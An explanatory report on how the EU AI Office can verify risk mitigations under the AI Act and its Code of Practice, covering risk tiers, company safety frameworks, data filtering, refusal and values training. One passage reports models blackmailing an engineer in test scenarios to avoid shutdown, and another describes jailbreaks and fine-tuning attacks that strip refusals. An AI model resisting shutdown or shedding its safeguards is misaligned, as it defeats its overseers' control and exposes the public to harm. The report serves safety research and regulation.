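# Risk mitigation measures for general-purpose AI models and how a regulator can verify them

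## What providers must do and what there is to verify

A risk mitigation measure, or mitigation, is anything an AI developer does to reduce a risk from its model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, put filters between a model and its users, restrict who may use the riskiest functions, and guard the model's files against theft. These measures were long voluntary. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks in them and reduce those they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce this obligation since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, must judge whether their safeguards are good enough, although there is no settled method for measuring that.

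### Which models and companies the law covers

The Act treats a model separately from the products that contain it. *Article 55*, part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's annotated edition of the Act, includes a definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many different tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the usual example. The European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. This distinction matters for verification because many mitigations are in those components, while the duties described below fall on the provider of the model.

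The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises it, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they allow exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that do not.

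The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, by any route, such as a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (the interface through which other firms' software calls the model). A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

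Most of what follows concerns a smaller group, the providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. A standard example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

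The Act uses training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities because computation is easy to count and capabilities are hard to measure. Under *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end at that point. If not, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so prolonging the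 argument does not postpone them.

The 10^25 threshold may not pick out the right models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, discussed below, wrote in a statement attached to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one about scope, because the AI Office would have to check the safeguards of each additional provider.

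### The duties themselves

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation available for the AI Office, including how they trained and tested the model. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

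Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and a written record of it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
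- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

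Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not list acceptable mitigations or set a level to which a risk must fall. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, gives some guidance on timing. It calls for evaluation, particularly before the first release, by internal or independent testers as appropriate, and for continuous assessment and mitigation over the model's whole life. The provider's duty therefore continues after launch, and a regulator needs to check compliance more than once.

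### The Code of Practice and its legal weight

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. From here on, "the Code" refers to the Safety and Security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories of that chapter commit to identifying a model's systemic risks, analysing each one, and deciding whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds mitigations and repeats the process from the beginning. At a minimum, it must complete the full process before placing the model on the market. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;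 loss of control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider describes its general approach in a standing document, the Framework, and reports on each model to the AI Office in a Model Report.

A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The AI Office can still conclude that a particular signatory has fallen short. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, states that codes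 of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption, although CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offers one.

Providers still have good reasons to sign the Code. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has announced that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the AI Office must assess its case without an agreed set of commitments to compare it with.

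The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers. Many of the 28 are small companies that probably have no model close to the threshold, so the number of signatories overstates how much safety work is happening under the Code.

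Complying with a harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. No such standard appears to exist yet for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols, but no official standard specifies those protocols.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act only days before enforcement began. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. It does not change Articles 51, 53 or 55, or the articles on the Commission's powers over model providers.

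Three of its changes affect this subject. The Commission now assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result, instead of approving the codes by a formal implementing act. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and gained powers of on-site inspection over them. Those powers concern the rules for systems, not the model duties in Article 55. The Act also now contains a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

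On 2 August 2026 the Commission's powers over model providers took effect. There are three:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so.
- Under Article 93 it can require corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market.

Fines back up all three. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

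The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect expert conversations with each provider, and to use these formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. The first formal requests for information nonetheless went out quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers before the authorities, reports that they reached providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models.

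The AI Office is short of staff, so the order in which it checks things matters. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. The two figures may not describe exactly the same unit, but the shortfall looks large either way.

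### Four questions about any mitigation

Take an invented provider, Tarn. Its model has passed 10^25 operations, and Tarn has signed the Code. In testing, Tarn found that the model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It therefore built a filter, a smaller program that reads each request and each draft answer and blocks those that would provide such help. Neither the Act nor the Code contains a checklist for examining this filter, but the duty to mitigate comes down to four questions:

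1. Does the mitigation exist?
2. Is it running on the version of the model that people use?
3. Does it work?
4. Is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the mitigation in place, acceptable?

They build on one another, so even an excellent test result for a filter does not matter if Tarn has switched the filter off. Each is also harder than the one before, for a different reason.

The filter's existence is the easiest thing to establish because building a filter leaves evidence. Tarn can hand over the design, source code and development records, and demonstrate the filter. But under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a Framework describes both implemented and *planned* measures, so an official who finds the filter in Tarn's Framework still has to ask whether it is implemented or only planned.

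Checking whether the filter is running is harder, because the answer can vary by access route and from day to day. Tarn sells access through its own app, an API and a cloud company, each of which could have different settings, and it updates the model often. All the direct evidence is on servers that Tarn or its partners control. An official who types a dangerous request into the app and gets a refusal learns little, since the model itself may have refused while the filter was off. If Tarn released the model for download, the download would not include the filter, which runs on Tarn's servers.

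Even if the AI Office could see every server, it would not know whether the filter works, because that depends on what people will try in future, including things no tester has thought of. Tests can cover only a sample of what people might try. The filter can also fail by blocking so much ordinary biology that researchers and doctors can no longer use the model. The Code's preamble warns against "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and says that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge".

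Even a perfectly accurate test result would not settle whether the residual risk is acceptable. Suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. A person who made 100 attempts would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The real figure could be far lower if Tarn closes suspicious accounts early, or higher if people learn from their failures. The resulting harm would depend on how many people have the intent, what else they would need, and how much the model's answer adds to what they could find elsewhere. Testing the filter does not measure these factors, and there is hardly any data on several of them.

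The Act gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Under the Code, providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must do so in advance, which, as CSET points out, keeps them from relaxing the criteria when a launch date approaches. The AI Office therefore has to judge both Tarn's estimate of the remaining risk and the limit Tarn chose to measure it against.

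## Turning an identified risk into a requirement that can be checked

The Code requires providers to put both the estimate and the limit in writing. Measures 2.1 to 4.2 set out the steps from naming a risk to deciding whether to proceed. Each step makes the provider's claim more specific, so the AI Office can check it more easily. But the provider supplies most of the content, and some of the most important numbers are the least supported by evidence.

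### From a named risk to a decision

Under Measure 2.1, a provider lists possible risks, starting from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, and keeps those that fit the rest of the definition. Whatever is on that list, the provider must also assess four risks that the Code calls "specified systemic risks": loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control, in the Code's text as published by the Future of Life Institute, means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means that the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

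A weapons or cyberattack risk counts if the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they could do. Tarn's biological risk therefore counts even if its model could never guide anyone through every step of making a weapon.

The provider then writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2), each describing a specific way the harm might come about. Tarn might describe four people with undergraduate training in biology, none of them specialists, who use its app for several weeks to get past problems that would otherwise have stopped them. An official can infer from this that a fair test of the filter needs testers who know some biology, don't give up easily and spread their questions over many conversations. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their detail to what is "appropriate", so a provider can make a risk look smaller by leaving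 scenarios out. If Tarn writes only about amateurs using the app, its assessment will omit the risk of a well-funded team stealing the model's files. The AI Office is well placed to notice such gaps because it can compare Model Reports from several providers.

Next, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4). The Code accepts either numbers or a label such as "moderate". Providers often use words. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, from a chain of claims that various things are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Such wording may honestly reflect thin evidence, but it is hard to check because two readers can take "somewhat unlikely" to mean quite different probabilities, and nobody can say exactly what follows from combining several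 such claims.

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to compare its risk estimate with a limit. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability that trigger stated mitigations. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the provider decides what it would do before the model reaches that tier. The provider must also state in its Framework when it expects to reach the next tier.

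METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for such requirements, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the model's files to a stated level on a security scale by the research organisation RAND. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber functions. An outside tester could run the challenges and get a clear answer on whether a model has reached the tier. But METR warns that the listed mitigations may not be sufficient for the tier, and the choice of eight-hour challenges as the point where serious damage becomes likely is also a judgement.

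The provider must also leave a safety margin below the unacceptable level, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may get around or disable the mitigations. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective training computation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this buffer in October 2024 with more general requirements because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine its size. Nothing suggests that the AI Office has a better method, so it will mostly have to judge the provider's reasons for its margin.

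Finally, under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary until a new round of mitigation and assessment shows that they are. The provider must justify a decision to proceed in the Model Report and, under Measure 7.2, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions may be the most useful item for an authority. If Tarn writes that its justification no longer holds once anyone finds a general method of getting past the filter, the authority can rely on the discovery of such a method without having to argue about probabilities.

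### Tarn's risk in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1,000 groups a year make a serious attempt to use Tarn's model for a biological attack, that 5% of them get past the safeguards, and that the model's help adds 0.1 percentage points to a group's chance of success. Then:

1,000 × 5% × 0.1% = 0.05 expected events a year

This is one event every 20 years on average. If Tarn improves the filter so that only 0.5% get past, the result is 0.005 events per year, or one every 200 years.

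An attempt here means a group's whole effort, however many requests it sends. Suppose each group sends 100 dangerous requests, and every request has the same independent chance of getting past the safeguards. A 5% success rate per group then corresponds to a failure rate of about one request in 2,000, and a 0.5% success rate to about one in 20,000. Confirming failure rates that low takes a very large test.

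The factors differ a lot in how well an authority can check them:

| Factor | Invented value | What an authority can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1,000 | Partly measurable. Tarn's records contain blocked requests and closed accounts, but not people's intentions or the attempts that nobody noticed. |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 5%, then 0.5% | Measurable for the methods that testers try. Whether future attackers will do better is a judgement. |
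| Added chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | Mostly judgement. Studies can compare how people perform on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model, but nobody can test the real thing. |
| Harm per event | Not in the sum | Judgement, informed by past outbreaks and attacks. |

Errors in these factors multiply. If the true number of attempts is 100 or 10,000, the original 0.05 becomes 0.005 or 0.5. This uncertainty alone is at least as large as the effect of the better filter.

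An authority can be more confident that Tarn has reduced the risk than that the remaining risk is low. If the other factors stay the same, letting a tenth as many groups through cuts the risk to a tenth, whatever the other numbers are. But the groups that still get through may be more capable than average. At 0.5%, five groups a year get through. If those are the most capable ones, and the model adds a full percentage point to their chances, the expected number of events is 5 × 1% = 0.05, the same as before the improvement. An average success rate would not show this, so the authority also needs to know how skilled the successful testers were.

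The safety margin can then decide whether Tarn may release the model. Say Tarn's Framework sets the limit at 0.01 expected events a year. With the better filter, the estimate is 0.005, which meets the limit. With a tenfold margin, the estimate would have to be down to 0.001, and Tarn could not release the model. Tarn wants to launch, and it has a lot of freedom over the result because it proposes the limit, the margin and most of the estimate.

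### Three kinds of requirement

An authority could try to limit this freedom by requiring a particular mitigation, process or result. For Tarn, the mitigation might be running a filter on every request. The process might be assessing the risk, testing the filter and having an outsider review the work. The result might be that no more than 0.5% of serious attempts succeed.

A prescribed mitigation is the easiest to verify. Officials can check that the filter exists and, with more effort, that it is running. But Tarn could comply with a filter that catches only the most obvious wording. Lists also go out of date. Anthropic's earlier policies specified controls for each level of capability, and Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future levels. The Code comes closest to this approach in security, where Measure 6.2 refers to a list of protections but allows alternatives that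 achieve the same objectives. For filters and other safety mitigations, it gives only examples and requires the provider's chosen measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

Before the Code existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts to find out which mitigations should be mandatory. Their paper, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, covers 27 measures and four areas of risk: critical sectors, democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and bias and discrimination. Depending on the area, the share who agreed that a measure would be effective was 70–91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, 70–86% for risk assessments before release, 62–87% for outside audits before release, and 51–84% for filtering inputs and outputs. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures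 technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues concluded that regulation should mandate reporting, independent oversight and several layers of mitigation.

The survey is useful for deciding what to look at first. If Tarn had no filter, an official could reasonably ask why it disagreed with most of these experts. But the 84% figure is the share of experts who agreed that filters are effective, not the share of attacks a filter stops, and none of the survey's numbers can be used in Tarn's calculation. The survey also assumed that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, so it leaves out what an authority has to check. Only about six respondents worked in industry, so the survey had little input from people with experience of running these safeguards. Filtering is the only technical safeguard among the top eight measures. The rest concern assessment,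 scrutiny, thresholds and company governance, so the survey supports prescribing processes at least as much as it supports prescribing mitigations.

Most of the Code consists of process requirements. An authority can use records and interviews to verify that Tarn did the assessment, that it fixed its criteria before seeing the results, and that the right people approved the release. Tarn could do all of this properly and still reach a favourable conclusion by assuming 100 attempts a year instead of 1,000. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a related criticism of the Act's reliance on self-regulation. They argue that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours process requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,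 Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which would restrict what companies may do regardless of how well they document it.

Requiring a result targets what the public cares about and leaves the provider free to find the cheapest way of achieving it. But results can be hard to measure. Officials can partly test a limit on the share of attempts that succeed, but they can't test a limit of 0.01 events a year. Providers can also appear to meet such limits without reducing the risk. Tarn could tune its filter to a test it knows in advance, hire weak testers, or lower the factors that rest on judgement. Anthropic recommends something close to a result requirement for the whole industry. At the relevant tier, a developer should make a "strong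 argument" that neither users nor people who steal the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument is, and says that third parties should ultimately decide. In the expert survey, 51–78% supported limits, set by a third party, that halt development or release when a model crosses them.

No single kind of requirement is enough for Tarn. The AI Office can check that the filter is in place, as it would for a prescribed mitigation. It can also test what share of attempts get past the filter, as it would for a required result, preferably with testers and methods that Tarn did not choose. For the number of attempts and the added chance of success, it can check little except how Tarn arrived at its figures.

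### How three companies set their tiers

Company frameworks of this type predate the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies contain conditions for halting development. The three compared here are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. Anthropic (2026) still listed its version as current on 2 December, and in May OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the company's two general tiers, "High" for models that could worsen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones.

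| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier relevant to Tarn's risk | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | The model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale" | High capability in biology or chemistry |
| What it triggers | Filters at least as robust as the company's first generation, access controls, continual testing and security controls | A recommended security level, plus safeguards that the company may choose when the model reaches the tier and must defend in a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; at Critical, during development too |

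None of these tiers contains a number, although the Code requires tiers to be measurable. A provider can make them measurable by naming the tests and scores that show a model has reached each tier, and an official should ask for those. Even a numerical tier can be hard to apply. Anthropic has one for AI that automates research. A model reaches it if, for example, it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The company revised this tier in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

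Anthropic's policy is the most specific about mitigations for this risk, but in February 2026 the company dropped a broader commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now commits only to its own plan, and treats the stricter industry-wide standard as a recommendation that it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace. In the same revision, it introduced regular public Risk Reports, with mandatory outside review in some cases. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI welcomes the transparency but notes that it still rests largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

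Google DeepMind tightened its framework in April 2026 by adding a lower set of tiers for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind defines its misuse tiers by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may take into account what other public models already offer when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If Tarn did the same and a competitor released an equally capable model without a filter, Tarn's 0.1 percentage points could shrink to almost nothing with no change to its own safeguards. The smaller figure can fairly describe the extra risk from one release, but if every provider reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its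 own release while the total risk grows.

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle manipulation through its terms of service and monitoring, would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, but that limit applied to the risk remaining after mitigation, so the change is smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how certain the company must be that the safeguards work, which is a more serious problem for anyone who has to check compliance.

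The Preparedness Framework alone would not meet the Code, which requires tiers for harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that fall outside its policy. Officials therefore need to establish which document a company is using as its Framework under the Code before they hold it to a particular tier. They should also look for exceptions based on competitors' behaviour. Measure 4.2 contains none, but a provider could try to write one into its own criteria for acceptable risk.

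Companies have already acted on these tiers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical tier for cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger that provides some safety margin without anyone having to quantify it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows such a pause even when none of its commitments requires one. An official therefore cannot conclude from a pause alone that a model has crossed a tier, and has even less basis for concluding from a release that a model has not crossed one.

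## Mitigations built into the model

A provider whose model reaches a risk tier can change the model itself or put safeguards around it, as Tarn did with its filter. Changing the model alters its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Any copy of the weights includes these changes, whereas a filter stays on the provider's servers. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code accepts both approaches but requires mitigations to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model drops its safeguards) and retraining, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

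Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and acquires most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on much smaller sets of examples to shape its behaviour. In Tarn's calculation, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model lowers the amount that the model adds to a group's chance of success, while training the model to refuse lowers the share of groups that get past the safeguards.

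### Filtering the training data

A provider can search its pretraining data for dangerous material and remove it before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), changing only the data. A program searched each document for terms from a biological word list, and more than 90% of documents passed without further review. The strict version of the filter removed all the others, while in a milder version a small language model reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

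The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public version, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability. The team then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for all 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

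Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, but this was only about three percentage points because the unfiltered model knew so little. Filtering did not significantly lower scores for prose, code or general knowledge.

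In the Anthropic experiment, the team first ranked its classifiers (programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless) on documents that an AI had written for the purpose. When the team added the top-ranked classifier as a second check on the real data, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filter. An official therefore shouldn't accept a classifier's accuracy as evidence of how the filter affected the model.

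A successor, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford were too small to show real dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

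The two studies disagree about how durable document filtering is. Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much text to retrain a document-filtered model as to retrain one whose knowledge they had removed after training. When they removed tokens instead of whole documents, they needed 13 times as much. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also cite a case in which filtering had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss model, and suggest that the details of the filter matter a lot.

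Even a model trained on well-filtered data can still use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, the filtered models did well. This matters for any model that can search the web, although someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. Filtering also seems to work for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

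Filtering training data takes little compute, but the provider has to choose the filter before pretraining, and correcting a mistake can require retraining the model. Filtering may also remove knowledge that doctors and biologists need. To avoid these problems, Anthropic has studied confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) to modules that the provider can switch on or off.

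Filtering should produce good records: the word lists and classifiers, the threshold for removal, the share of data removed, and tests of models with and without the filter. Little of this is public. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, notes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that none of the providers that report filtering describe their methods. But Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations and give it to the AI Office on request.

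### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, developers collect dangerous and harmless requests with suitable answers, then fine-tune the model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than pretraining, and providers can repeat it whenever they find a gap. It stops people who ask plainly and give up after a refusal, who probably account for most casual misuse.

The main side effect of refusal training is that the model may also refuse legitimate requests. Data filtering can make this worse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on data with only tokens removed learned to tell the two apart better than an unfiltered model did.

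Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a jailbreak or some retraining can bring it out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 models with downloadable weights to nine kinds of tampering. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack pushed the compliance score above 0.74. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. This concerns Tarn even if it keeps its weights private, because many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. An official should ask whether the customers' versions went through the same safety tests as the original.

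Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must list the topics the model should refuse and include the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An official can compare both with the model's actual behaviour. To separate the effects of refusal training and Tarn's filter, the official would need results for the model with the filter off, and for a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training.

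### Training in values and character

Providers cannot write a refusal example for every situation, especially now that models carry out long tasks on their own. Some therefore try to teach a model general values. This approach mainly addresses loss of control and would do little to reduce Tarn's biological risk.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated which training of this kind carries over to new situations. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Across three tests of this type, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with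 almost three times as much data, to about 1%.

The team then matched that result with a data set one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user described an ethical problem and the model gave careful advice but faced no dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was critical, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

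Training on the advice data also gave the best result on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on scenarios like the test did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so the training had left most of the problem in place and made it harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

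An official should therefore ask whether the provider trained the model on anything resembling its tests, and give more weight to results from situations the training did not cover. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the limitations of each safety mitigation, and gives as one example training that makes future bad behaviour harder to identify.

Reading the training data is not enough to establish whether a model has good values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model.

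### Removing knowledge after training

If Tarn finds the biological risk only after pretraining, it can try unlearning, which means adjusting the finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. Developers typically need one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. They then change the weights so that the model no longer gives useful answers about the first set but responds to the second as before. This takes much less compute than pretraining again, but it can damage the model's knowledge of related subjects.

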